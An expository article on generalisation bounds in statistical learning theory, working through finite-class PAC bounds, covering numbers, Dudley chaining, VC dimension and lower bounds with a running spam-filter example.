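# Generalisation bounds that scale with the dimension of the hypothesis class

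## What is a generalisation bound, and what could it depend on?

A generalisation bound is a guaranteed upper limit on the error that a rule learned from examples will make on new cases. Such bounds are the core results of statistical learning theory, a field whose basic theorems go back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. They are used mainly to work out how much data a learner needs. For many problems, if d numbers describe each candidate rule, the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to d, even though there are infinitely many candidates. The reason is not obvious, and the simplest bound in the field cannot establish this because it depends on the number of candidates.

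Suppose a spam filter looks at five words. It multiplies the number of times each word occurs in a message by that word's weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Any choice of the five weights and the threshold gives a filter. The set of filters that the learner can choose from is the hypothesis class, H, and each filter in it is a hypothesis. A class is parametric if a fixed number d of real parameters describes each of its members, so this class is parametric with d = 6.

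The true error of a filter is the probability that it misclassifies a new message. The learner cannot observe the true error, but can compute the empirical error, which is the share of the n training messages that the filter misclassifies. Everything below assumes that training and future messages come independently from the same distribution, which the learner need not know. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an example where this assumption fails, a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Spammers violate the assumption on purpose when they rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

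If the learner fixes a filter before looking at the data, its empirical error is an unbiased estimate of its true error. This is no longer true if the learner picks the filter because it did well on the sample. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough poor archers take part, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen. A generalisation bound has to allow for this, so it must depend on the hypothesis class as well as on the amount of data.

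*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced what became the standard guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has error at most ε. The guarantee must allow for δ because the sample may be unrepresentative, and for ε because even a good sample will miss some rare kinds of message. The sample complexity of a class is the number of examples a learner needs to meet the guarantee whatever the distribution. Valiant also wanted the learner to finish in a polynomial number of steps. The definition in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) leaves out computing time, as do the bounds below.

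### A finite class with a perfect rule in it

Suppose that some filter in H makes no errors, which learning theorists call the realizable case. Suppose also that each of the six numbers can take only ten values. There are then 10^6 possible settings, and fewer filters than that because some settings give the same filter. The learner picks any filter that classifies all n training messages correctly. The perfect filter does, so there is always at least one to pick. We want to know how likely the learner is to pick a bad filter, meaning one whose true error is above ε.

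A fixed bad filter gets a random message right with probability less than 1 − ε. The messages are independent, so it gets all n of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn).

The learner can go wrong only if at least one bad filter in the class gets through all n messages. At this point the proof needs the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad filters, so

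P(some bad filter fits all n examples) ≤ |H| · e^(−εn).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ, and taking logarithms, gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

That is the whole proof. It does not use the fact that the filters are linear, and it holds for any distribution of messages.

With |H| = 1,000,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and their sum divided by 0.05 is 368.4. So 369 labelled messages are enough to choose among a million filters. We can check this by following the steps of the proof. A filter with a 5% error rate gets all 369 messages right with a probability of about 6 in a billion. Adding up that probability for a million filters gives about 0.6%, which is below the 1% allowed.

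So few messages are enough because each extra one multiplies a bad filter's chance of getting through by 0.95 or less, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Squaring the size of the class, to 10^12 filters, only doubles ln|H|, from 13.8 to 27.6, and raises the requirement from 369 messages to 645. Greater confidence also takes relatively little extra data. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the original 369 to 553. Greater accuracy takes more, since reducing the error from 5% to 0.5% requires ten times the data. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) gives the same result solved for the error, ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.18% for a million filters and 10,000 messages.

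### When no rule is perfect

A perfect filter rarely exists for real mail. Two messages may have identical counts of the five words even though only one is spam, and no filter in the class can classify both correctly. In the agnostic case, the learner does not assume that H contains a perfect rule, and aims for an error within ε of the best rule's error. If the best filter in the class errs on 20% of messages and ε is 0.05, the learner's filter should err on at most 25%.

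The learner now picks the filter with the lowest empirical error, a method called empirical risk minimisation. According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the question of classical theory is how large a sample this method needs to come close to the best rule in the class.

For a finite class the answer takes one more ingredient. Suppose that every filter's empirical error lies within ε/2 of its true error. Then the chosen filter's true error is at most ε/2 above its empirical error. Its empirical error is no higher than that of the best filter, which is itself at most ε/2 above the best filter's true error. The two halves add up to ε, as required. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability that any one filter strays further than ε/2: it is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). The union bound multiplies this by |H|, and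 solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

For the same million filters and the same ε and δ, the requirement jumps from 369 messages to 15,292.

Most of the increase comes from replacing 1/ε with 1/ε², which is needed because observed error rates are noisy. In the realizable case, the learner can discard a filter after one mistake, and a filter with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε messages on average. In the agnostic case, good filters also make mistakes, so the learner has to distinguish between error rates such as 20% and 25%. The random error in a rate observed over n messages shrinks like 1/√n, so getting it below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² messages. The bound still depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

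### Why the learner cannot consider every rule

A class can be too large to learn from even though the finite-class bound depends on its size only through a logarithm. In Seldin's example, there are 2n students, and the learner wants to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "even" and "odd" to the IDs, so after seeing n students the learner can always find a rule that fits them perfectly. But at least half the students are still unseen, and the rule's answers for them are no better than coin flips, so the expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The finite-class bound gives no useful guarantee here, because ln|H| is about 1.39n, so n would have to be at least 1.39n/ε, which is impossible for any ε below 1.

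The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every learning method. For any yes/no prediction algorithm and any number of training examples n smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution, and a rule that is perfect on it, for which the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. As in the birthday example, this is because when every labelling is possible, the labels of the inputs the learner has seen carry no information about the rest. A learner whose class happened to contain the right rule and few others would do well on the same problem.

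A learner therefore brings in prior knowledge by restricting the class, and that knowledge may be wrong. The error of the learned filter is the error of the best rule in the class (the approximation error) plus the excess from choosing on a finite sample (the estimation error). The agnostic bound controls only the estimation error. If every rule in the class is poor, a learner with plenty of data will reliably find one close to the best, but its error will still be high.

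### Repeated decisions

So far the learner has studied a sample and then committed to a rule. In many problems, the learner has to act from the start and learn along the way. The natural measure is then regret, which is the reward lost over T rounds compared with a stated benchmark. Seldin's benchmark is the best prediction rule in hindsight from a restricted set. If the best of the million filters would have made 30 mistakes on a year's mail and the learner made 75, the regret is 45 mistakes. Other settings use other benchmarks, so a regret figure means little unless the reader knows which benchmark it uses.

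A useful regret bound grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. If the regret is 10√T, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. This average corresponds to ε in a generalisation bound.

The logarithm of the class size can also bound the number of mistakes a learner makes when messages arrive one at a time. Suppose again that one of the million filters is perfect. The learner classifies each message by a majority vote among the filters that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining filters were wrong, and the learner drops them. Twenty wrong votes would leave less than one filter, but the perfect filter is never dropped, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many messages arrive. This holds even if the messages are not independent.

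### A class with one real parameter

When the parameters are real numbers, the simplest filter has only one. Another program gives each message a suspicion score, and the filter flags every message whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be any real number, so H and ln|H| are infinite, and the finite-class bound gives no guarantee however much data there is.

*Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* identifies the union bound as the obstacle. The union bound holds for any list of events, finite or infinite, although the paper says it holds only for finite collections of sets. Seldin's "Occam's razor" bound uses the infinite case by giving each hypothesis its own share of δ, and hypotheses with smaller shares get weaker guarantees. But the real numbers can't be arranged in a list, so this method doesn't work for the threshold filter.

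Yet the threshold is easy to learn. Suppose that a perfect threshold exists, that scores vary continuously, and that the learner picks any threshold that fits the sample. Consider two strips of scores, one just above the perfect threshold and one just below, each wide enough to contain a new message's score with probability ε. If at least one training message falls in each strip, the learner's threshold must lie between those messages, and its error is at most ε. A given strip contains none of the n training messages with probability (1 − ε)^n. By the union bound, the probability of failure is at most 2e^(−εn), so n ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε messages are enough to keep it below or equal to δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 106 messages. By these two bounds, the infinite class needs less data than the class of a million filters.

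So a count of hypotheses is the wrong thing to measure. The designer of the five-word filter could square its million settings by adding six more words, which makes twelve numbers with ten values each, or by keeping the five words and allowing each number a hundred values instead of ten. Either change gives 10^12 settings and raises the bound from 369 messages to 645. But the new words allow distinctions that the old filters could not make, while the finer settings mostly add near-copies of existing filters. Near-copies tend to make the same mistakes on the same messages, so if one fits the sample by luck, the others probably do too. The union bound adds the probabilities of these lucky fits as if no two could happen together.

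Seldin also concludes that the "richness" of the set matters rather than the number of rules in it, because similar rules tend to do well by luck on the same samples. Learning theorists measure richness mainly by covering numbers and the VC dimension. A covering number is the number of hypotheses needed to have one within a chosen distance of every hypothesis in the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

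## Why does the number of parameters matter rather than the number of hypotheses?

A computer stores each real number with a fixed number of bits, so in practice a class with real parameters is finite. A parameter of b bits can take at most 2^b values, and d such parameters have at most 2^(bd) joint settings, which is the count that *Learning In Practice* (2019) gives for linear models. The finite-class bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, and

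ln|H| ≤ bd ln 2.

The number of settings grows exponentially with d, so its logarithm grows in proportion to d.

A filter with ten parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^320 settings, or about 2 × 10^96, so ln|H| is at most 221.8. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and 4,529 messages are enough in the realizable case. Going from ten parameters to twenty squares the number of settings but slightly less than doubles the number of messages, to 8,965, because ln(1/δ) stays the same. In the agnostic case, the same change raises the number of messages from about 182,000 to about 359,000.

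In *CS229 Lecture notes*, written for a university machine learning course, Ng goes through this argument with 64-bit numbers. He warns that it is not the "right" argument, although he considers its conclusion roughly correct. One weakness is that the bound depends on the number format, because it counts near-copies as separate hypotheses, as it did with the finer settings of the five-word filter. Storing the ten parameters in 64 bits each instead of 32 raises the requirement to 8,965 messages, and using 16 bits lowers it to 2,311.

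Ng also objects that the same class can be described in several ways. He replaces each weight θ in a linear classifier by u² − v², where u and v are separate parameters. Every real number is a difference of two squares, so the set of classifiers stays the same, but the number of parameters doubles and so does the bound. A better proof would be based on how much the classifiers in the class differ from one another.

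### Counting hypotheses at a chosen distance

The covering number N(ε) of a hypothesis class is the length of the shortest list of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within distance ε of one on the list. Here ε is a distance between hypotheses, not an error rate. The logarithm of N(ε) is called the metric entropy of the class. The union bound only has to be applied to the hypotheses on the list, because every other hypothesis is close to one of them.

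Suppose that the possible settings of the d parameters form a ball of radius R, meaning that the squares of the parameters add up to at most R². Measure the distance between two settings in the ordinary way. For any ε up to R,

(R/ε)^d ≤ N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2R/ε)^d.

*PAC Learning; Infinite H* (Sutherland, 2024) and *Packing and Covering Numbers* (Szepesvári and Chandak, 2023) prove both halves by comparing volumes. They need only the fact that a ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume c·r^d, where c depends on d but not on r.

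For the lower limit, suppose N small balls of radius ε cover the large ball. Their volumes must add up to at least the volume of the large ball, so N·c·ε^d ≥ c·R^d. Dividing by c·ε^d gives N ≥ (R/ε)^d.

For the upper limit, we pick points in the large ball one at a time, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones. The balls of radius ε/2 around these points do not overlap, because their centres are more than ε apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2. If there are M points, comparing volumes gives M·c·(ε/2)^d ≤ c·(R + ε/2)^d, so M ≤ (1 + 2R/ε)^d. The picking must therefore stop. When it does, every point of the large ball lies within ε of a picked point, since otherwise we could pick that one too. The picked points therefore form a cover, so the smallest cover has at most M points.

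With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the list needs between 10 and 21 hypotheses for one parameter, between 100 and 441 for two, and between 10^10 and about 1.7 × 10^13 for ten. For ten parameters, the logarithm of the covering number is between 23.0 and 30.4. Doubling the number of parameters doubles both limits, whereas halving ε to 0.05 adds only about 7 to each.

The metric entropy is thus d times a term that grows slowly as ε shrinks. This has the same form as the finite-precision formula, with ln(1 + 2R/ε) in place of b ln 2. But the number format fixed b, whereas we can choose ε in the proof, and it need not be finer than the data can resolve.

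### From a cover to an error bound

A list of parameter settings is useful only if nearby settings give rules that behave alike. Sutherland works this out for logistic regression, a method that suits the spam filter. The weighted sum of word counts is now a confidence score, positive for spam and negative for legitimate mail. The threshold becomes one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. Each message has a label y, which is 1 for spam and −1 otherwise. The loss on a message is ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), which is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero.

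Suppose two weight vectors lie within ε of each other and no input vector is longer than C. Their scores on any message then differ by at most Cε. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so their losses also differ by at most Cε. The same bound holds for the average loss on the training sample and for the expected loss on new messages. Moving from one weight vector to the other therefore changes the gap between expected loss and training loss by at most 2Cε.

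Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound control this gap for the N(ε) weight vectors on the list. Every other vector is within ε of one of them. If all possible losses lie in an interval of length 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every weight vector in the class satisfies

gap ≤ 2Cε + √((ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A short, coarse list makes the first term large, and a long, fine list makes the second term large. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, states a bound of the same form for any class with finite covers and takes the distance that gives the smallest total. The second term shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so there is little to gain from making ε much smaller than that. Sutherland sets ε = R/√(8n). For R = C = 1, the losses do lie in an interval of length 1, and the result is

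gap ≤ (1 + √(ln(1/δ) + (d/2) ln(72n))) / √(2n).

For large n this is of order √(d ln n / n). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the best rule then shows that the expected loss of the learner's rule exceeds that of the best rule by at most an amount of the same order.

With ten parameters, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.067. With twenty parameters it is at most 0.091, and about 19,000 examples bring it back to 0.067. So the amount of data needed for a given gap again grows roughly in proportion to d. At 10,000 examples, the term for each parameter is ½ ln(720,000), or 6.7, the same as for a parameter of just under ten bits in the finite-precision argument. At a million examples, it corresponds to 13 bits. Samples of these sizes are too small to make use of 32-bit precision, which is why the finite-precision bound overestimated the data needed.

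The essential assumption is that the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters, meaning that a change of size t in the parameters changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of t. Sutherland considers some form of this condition necessary. The proof also uses bounds on the size of the parameters, the inputs and the loss.

The argument also works for nonlinear families. Szepesvári and Chandak treat any family of functions whose values change by at most L times the change in the parameters, and *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) uses the same reduction. Parameter settings within ε/L of each other give functions within ε of each other, so the covering number is at most (1 + 2RL/ε)^d. Its logarithm is therefore at most d log(1 + 2RL/ε), which grows only logarithmically with L when the family is more sensitive to its parameters.

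The original spam filter, which answers only yes or no, does not meet the condition, because moving its threshold past a training message changes the empirical error by 1/n, however small the move. For such filters, it makes more sense to measure distance by the share of messages on which two filters disagree, and to bound the covering number without using the distance between parameters.

### How chaining removes the extra logarithm

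The factor ln n in √(d ln n / n) comes from using a single, very fine list, in which many hypotheses are again near-copies of each other. The mathematician Richard Dudley developed a method called chaining, which accounts for this by using lists at many scales.

Take lists at distances 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For a function f in the class, let f_i be a member of the i-th list that lies within 2^(−i) of f. Then

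f = f_0 + (f_1 − f_0) + (f_2 − f_1) + …

Each bracket is a step towards f, and the steps get shorter. Chaining bounds the random error of each step separately and adds up the results.

*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) describes how to measure this random error. A coin toss colours each training example red or blue, and each function's total on the blue examples is subtracted from its total on the red ones. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest such difference in the class, divided by n. The expected gap between true and empirical averages is at most twice this number. For finitely many functions of size at most s, Massart's lemma limits the Rademacher complexity to s·√(2 ln(number of functions)/n).

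We can now apply the lemma to the i-th step. Both f_i and f_(i−1) are close to f, so they differ by at most 3 × 2^(−i). The number of possible steps is at most the product of the lengths of two neighbouring lists, and its logarithm is of order d·i. The i-th step therefore adds an error of order 2^(−i)·√(d·i/n). The sum of 2^(−i)·√i over i ≥ 1 is about 1.35, so the total error is of order √(d/n), with no ln n. The fine lists are still long, but they are now needed only for short steps, which add little random error.

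Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, states the result as an integral over all distances. The Rademacher complexity is at most

4α + 12 ∫ √(ln N(ε)/n) dε,

where the integral runs from α upwards and α can be any number from zero up. The distance here is the root-mean-square difference between two functions on the training examples. For the logistic example with R = C = 1, ln N(ε) is at most d ln(3/ε) for distances up to 1 and zero beyond that. With α = 0, the integral is at most 1.42·√(d/n).

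Chaining improves the rate, but with these constants its bound is larger than the single-list bound at any sample size anyone could collect. It limits the expected gap to 2 × 12 × 1.42·√(d/n), or about 34·√(d/n). For ten parameters and 10,000 examples, this is 1.07, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. The single-list bound gave 0.067.

The improvement matters in theory because it closes the gap between upper and lower bounds. For yes/no rules, Vapnik and Chervonenkis first obtained a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², where ε is the error and d is the VC dimension. Alon and colleagues credit the removal of ln(1/ε) to Dudley's chaining, David Haussler's estimates of covering numbers and Michel Talagrand's bounds on random fluctuations. The resulting order, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², is the best possible in the worst case.

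### Classes that no fixed number of parameters describes

Some classes have finite covering numbers at every distance but can't be described by a finite list of parameters. One example is the class of 1-Lipschitz functions on the k-dimensional unit cube, which are all the functions whose value changes by at most t when the input moves by t. A learner using this class assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers.

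To see how large this class is, we can divide the cube into small cubes of side 2h and place a bump of height h, pointing up or down, in the middle of each. A slope of 1 is enough to get from zero to h and back within a small cube, so every combination of ups and downs is a function in the class. There are (1/(2h))^k small cubes, so there are 2^((1/(2h))^k) such functions. Any two of them differ by 2h at the tip of some bump, so at any distance below h the list must contain a separate member for each function.

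With h = 0.1, there are 5 bumps for one input and almost 10 million for ten. For ten inputs, the logarithm of the covering number at distances just below 0.1 is therefore at least 6.8 million, compared with about 30 for the ball of ten parameters. *Non-Asymptotic Error Bounds for Bidirectional GANs* (2021) gives a matching upper limit on the logarithm of a constant times (1/ε)^k.

*Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) uses this contrast as an informal definition. A class is parametric if its entropy grows like the logarithm of 1/ε, and nonparametric if it grows like a power of 1/ε. Halving ε adds about d ln 2 to the entropy of a d-parameter class, but multiplies the entropy of the Lipschitz functions by about 2^k.

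Learning is slower when the covering numbers grow faster. If ln N(ε) grows like (1/ε)^k with k greater than 2, the integral in Dudley's bound becomes infinite at α = 0. The chain then has to stop at some positive α, which adds an error proportional to α, while the remaining steps contribute an error of order α^(1−k/2)/√n. The two errors balance at α = n^(−1/k), so the best rate the method can give is n^(−1/k). The factor 4 in front of α also matters here, because more data will not reduce that term if covers are available only above a certain distance. Alon and colleagues reduce the factor to 1, the smallest possible, by choosing the lists jointly so that successive approximations move closer together.

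For regression with squared error, *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (2013) gives rates for both kinds of class. If the entropy grows like (1/ε)^p, the excess error over the best function in the class shrinks like n^(−2/(2+p)) for p below 2 and like n^(−1/p) for p above 2. The table applies these rates to four classes, and its last column leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Class | Entropy grows like | Excess squared error shrinks like | Extra data needed to halve it |
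|---|---|---|---|
| d parameters | d ln(1/ε) | d ln(n/d)/n | 2 times |
| Convex Lipschitz functions of one input | (1/ε)^(1/2) | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times |
| Lipschitz functions of one input | 1/ε | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| Lipschitz functions of ten inputs | (1/ε)^10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |

These are agnostic rates. For p above 2, a learner can generally do better if the true function belongs to the class.

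The k in these rates is the dimension of the input. It is easy to confuse with the number of parameters because the two are nearly equal in a linear filter, where five words give six parameters. In general they are unrelated. A fifth-degree polynomial in one variable has six parameters and one input. A filter that flags messages over a certain length may take thousands of word counts as input, but it has one parameter. The amount of data needed has d as a factor in a parametric class and k in the exponent in the class of Lipschitz functions.

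The entropy of a class can also have both a logarithmic term and a power term. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Convexity Constrained Single Index Model* (2017) studies functions that combine d inputs into one weighted score and then apply an unknown convex Lipschitz function to it. The weights contribute at most d ln(3/ε) to the entropy, and the unknown function at most a constant times (1/ε)^(1/2). The power term dominates when ε is small, but its exponent stays at 1/2 however many inputs there are. Assuming that the inputs matter only through a single score therefore keeps the entropy from growing exponentially with d.

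### When the parameter count misleads

The covering argument gives an upper bound on the data needed. The lower limit (R/ε)^d applies to the length of the list and does not imply that a learner needs a correspondingly large number of examples. Sutherland notes that a different proof for the same linear class gives a gap of order RC/√n, which does not depend on d. With 10,000 parameters, 10,000 examples and R = C = 1, the covering bound is 1.84, which guarantees nothing, while RC/√n is 0.01. Here the limits on the lengths of the weight and input vectors restrict the class far more than the number of weights does.

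Ng's example with u² − v² shows another way the parameter count can be too high. Covering numbers avoid this problem if they use the distance between the functions themselves, because rewriting the parameters does not change the set of functions. The parameter count then gives only one estimate of the covering number, and a description with fewer parameters may give a better one.

The parameter count can also be far too low. Interleaving the digits of ten numbers packs them into one, so a single parameter can describe a ten-parameter class. The Lipschitz condition rules this out, because a small change in the single number, such as a change to its tenth digit, can noticeably alter one of the original ten. If the functions did change smoothly with the single parameter, a list of order 1/ε would cover the class, whereas ten independent parameters can require a list of order (1/ε)^10.

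A similar failure occurs with yes/no rules based on a sine wave whose only parameter is its frequency. At large inputs, a tiny change in frequency can reverse the answer, so a short list of frequencies does not closely approximate every rule. Rounding the frequency to 32 bits makes the class finite, and the finite-precision bound then gives a sample size of only 536 in the realizable case. That figure is correct for the rounded rules, but the best rounded rule may be much worse than the best rule with an exact frequency.

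## What does the VC dimension add to counting parameters?

An infinite class of yes/no rules can label a finite sample in only finitely many ways. For example, a filter might flag every message whose score exceeds a threshold. Given n messages with different scores, the threshold can lie below all the scores, between two neighbouring scores or above them all, which makes n + 1 positions. Two thresholds in the same gap label the sample identically, so the class produces only n + 1 of the 2^n possible labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis based their theory on this count. It does not use the distance between parameters, so it also works for yes/no rules.

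### Shattering

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size. Finding one shattered set of d points proves that the dimension is at least d. To prove that it is no larger, we must show that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points.

The threshold filter has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single message, since the threshold can lie on either side of the message's score. It can't shatter two, because no threshold flags the message with the lower score and lets the other one through.

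Now suppose the filter flags scores inside an interval. An interval can contain both, just one or neither of two different scores, so this class shatters two points. It can't shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2, which equals the number of parameters, since an interval is defined by its two endpoints.

A linear filter with k word counts as inputs flags a message x if w·x > b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the counts and b is the threshold. Geometrically, it flags the points in a half-space. Its VC dimension is k + 1, again the number of parameters.

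The dimension is at least k + 1 because we can choose the weights and b to produce any labelling of k + 1 particular messages: an empty one and k that each contain a different one of the words once. We give a word the weight 1 if we want to flag its message and −1 if we don't. We set b to −1/2 if we want to flag the empty message and to 1/2 otherwise. The empty message scores 0 and the others score 1 or −1, so every message gets the label we wanted.

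To see that the dimension is no larger, take any k + 2 points x_i and look for numbers a_i, not all zero, such that

Σ a_i x_i = 0 and Σ a_i = 0.

These are k + 1 linear equations in k + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists, and Σ a_i (w·x_i − b) = 0 for every filter. Suppose some filter flagged exactly the points with positive a_i. Then w·x_i − b would be positive wherever a_i is positive, and zero or negative wherever a_i is negative. No term of the sum would be negative and at least one would be positive, so the sum could not be zero. Therefore no filter produces this labelling, so the class does not shatter the k + 2 points. The five-word filter has k = 5, so its VC dimension is 6.

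### From one missing labelling to almost all of them

By definition, a class of VC dimension d misses at least one labelling of any d + 1 points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that it misses almost all labellings of a large sample. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, slightly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The number of labellings of n points is at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

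where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. Thresholds and intervals reach the first bound exactly. For the five-word filter and 10,000 messages, the second bound is about 10^22, whereas there are about 10^3010 conceivable labellings.

A short proof first establishes a stronger claim, that any finite family of labellings shatters at least as many sets of points as it has members. A single labelling shatters the empty set, so the claim holds for a family of one. A larger family has members that disagree on some point x, and can be split in two by the label of x. By induction, each half shatters at least as many sets as it has members, and none of these sets contains x. The whole family shatters every set that either half shatters. If both halves shatter a set S, the family also shatters S together with x. The family therefore shatters at least as many sets as the two halves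 have members in total, which proves the claim. Since the class shatters no set of more than d points, it shatters at most C(n,0) + … + C(n,d) subsets of the n points, and so produces at most that many labellings.

The second bound comes from multiplying each term C(n,i) by (n/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1. The sum is then at most (n/d)^d · (1 + d/n)^n, and (1 + d/n)^n is at most e^d.

The logarithm of the number of labellings is at most d ln(en/d). This bound, like the metric entropy of a parametric class, is d times a slowly growing term.

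### The ghost sample

We can't simply replace |H| with the number of labellings in the finite-class bound, because two filters that label the training sample identically can have very different true errors. The true error depends on all the messages that might arrive. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the training sample with a second sample of the same size. Learning theorists call this second sample, which exists only in the proof, a ghost sample.

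In the realizable case, suppose some filter with a true error above ε fits all n training messages. Now draw n further messages, called the ghost sample. On average, this filter misclassifies more than εn of them, and if n is at least 8/ε, it misclassifies at least εn/2 with probability at least 1/2. So the probability that such a filter exists is at most twice the probability that some filter makes no mistakes on the training sample and at least εn/2 on the ghost sample.

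The new event depends only on how the filters label 2n messages. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are at most (2en/d)^d such labellings, so we can apply the union bound to them.

It remains to bound the probability for a single labelling. Pair each training message with a ghost message, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the two swap places. This changes no probabilities, because all 2n messages come independently from the same distribution. For the new event to occur, every mistake must end up in the ghost sample. That is impossible if both messages in a pair are mistakes. Otherwise the mistakes lie in at least εn/2 different pairs, and each coin has to fall the right way, which has probability at most 2^(−εn/2). Altogether,

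P(some bad filter fits all n examples) ≤ 2 · (2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2).

As n increases, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than the power of n grows, so the bound falls to zero for any finite d. For the five-word filter with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires about 3,050 messages. The finite-precision count for the same six parameters requires 2,754 messages at 32 bits and 5,416 at 64 bits. The figure of 3,050 applies to all real-valued settings at once, so it doesn't depend on the number format.

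Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, use a version of the bound that is easier to solve for n. It gives

n ≥ (4/ε) · (2d ln(13/ε) + ln(2/δ)),

which is 5,763 messages for the same filter. The order is (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The ghost sample works in the agnostic case too, with an inequality like Hoeffding's for the coin tosses.

### Why no learner can manage with much less

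Unlike covering numbers, the VC dimension also gives a matching lower bound on the data needed, because the hypothesis class can produce every labelling of a shattered set.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) lists two classical lower bounds for the realizable case. Any learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples if ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, and at least ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ) if ε < 1/2.

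We can derive the first by choosing a difficult distribution. We take d points that the class shatters, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1 points. We label these rare points by coin tosses. Whatever the tosses, some rule in the class labels every point correctly, so the problem is realizable. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average (d − 1)/4 draws of rare points, so on average at least three quarters of the rare points remain unseen. The learner can only guess their labels, so its expected error on the rare points is at least 3/4 × 8ε × 1/2 = 3ε. That error can't exceed 8ε, so it must be above ε with probability at least 2/7. This probability is an average over the tosses, so for at least one fixed labelling the learner's error exceeds ε with probability at least 2/7.

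If the VC dimension is infinite, this argument works for every d, and no number of examples is enough. A class is therefore PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The argument concerns the worst-case distribution, so a learner may need far less data on a particular stream of mail.

The constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. For the five-word filter, the two lower bounds are 4 and 88 messages, and the upper bound is about 3,050.

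In the agnostic case, the labels of the d points can be noisy. If each label is a coin toss with a bias of order ε, finding the more likely label of one point takes about 1/ε² examples of that point, so doing this for all d points takes about d/ε² examples. With the term for δ, the lower bound is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Empirical risk minimisation achieves this rate, by the earlier chaining argument. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) cites this rate and its realizable counterpart together as the "Fundamental Theorem of PAC learning".

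### The last logarithm in the realizable case

For the realizable case, a factor of ln(1/ε) still separated the upper bound from the lower one. A learner that returns an arbitrary rule fitting the sample can need this many more examples. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of message, the class contains every rule that flags at most six kinds, and the correct rule flags none. The VC dimension is 6. While at least six kinds are missing from the sample, the learner may return a rule that flags six of them, with an error of 6%. The expected number of missing kinds falls to six only after about 280 messages. In general, collecting nearly all kinds takes on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) draws, because towards the end most draws repeat kinds already seen.

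A learner is proper if it always returns a rule from the class. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, notes that for some classes no proper learner can avoid this logarithm. An optimal learner for such a class must therefore sometimes return a rule from outside it, even though the class contains a perfect one.

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a learner whose expected error has a bound without the logarithm. The learner lists every labelling that the class can produce on the n training messages and the new one. It forms a graph by connecting labellings that differ on exactly one message, and gives each connection a direction. The training labels leave at most two possible labellings, and if there are two, the learner picks the one that their connection points to. Every part of the graph, including the whole, has at most d connections per labelling,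 which lets the learner choose directions so that at most d connections leave any labelling. If each of the n + 1 messages took its turn as the new one, the learner would err on at most d of them. Its expected error is therefore at most d/(n + 1), which for the five-word filter is 5% after 119 messages.

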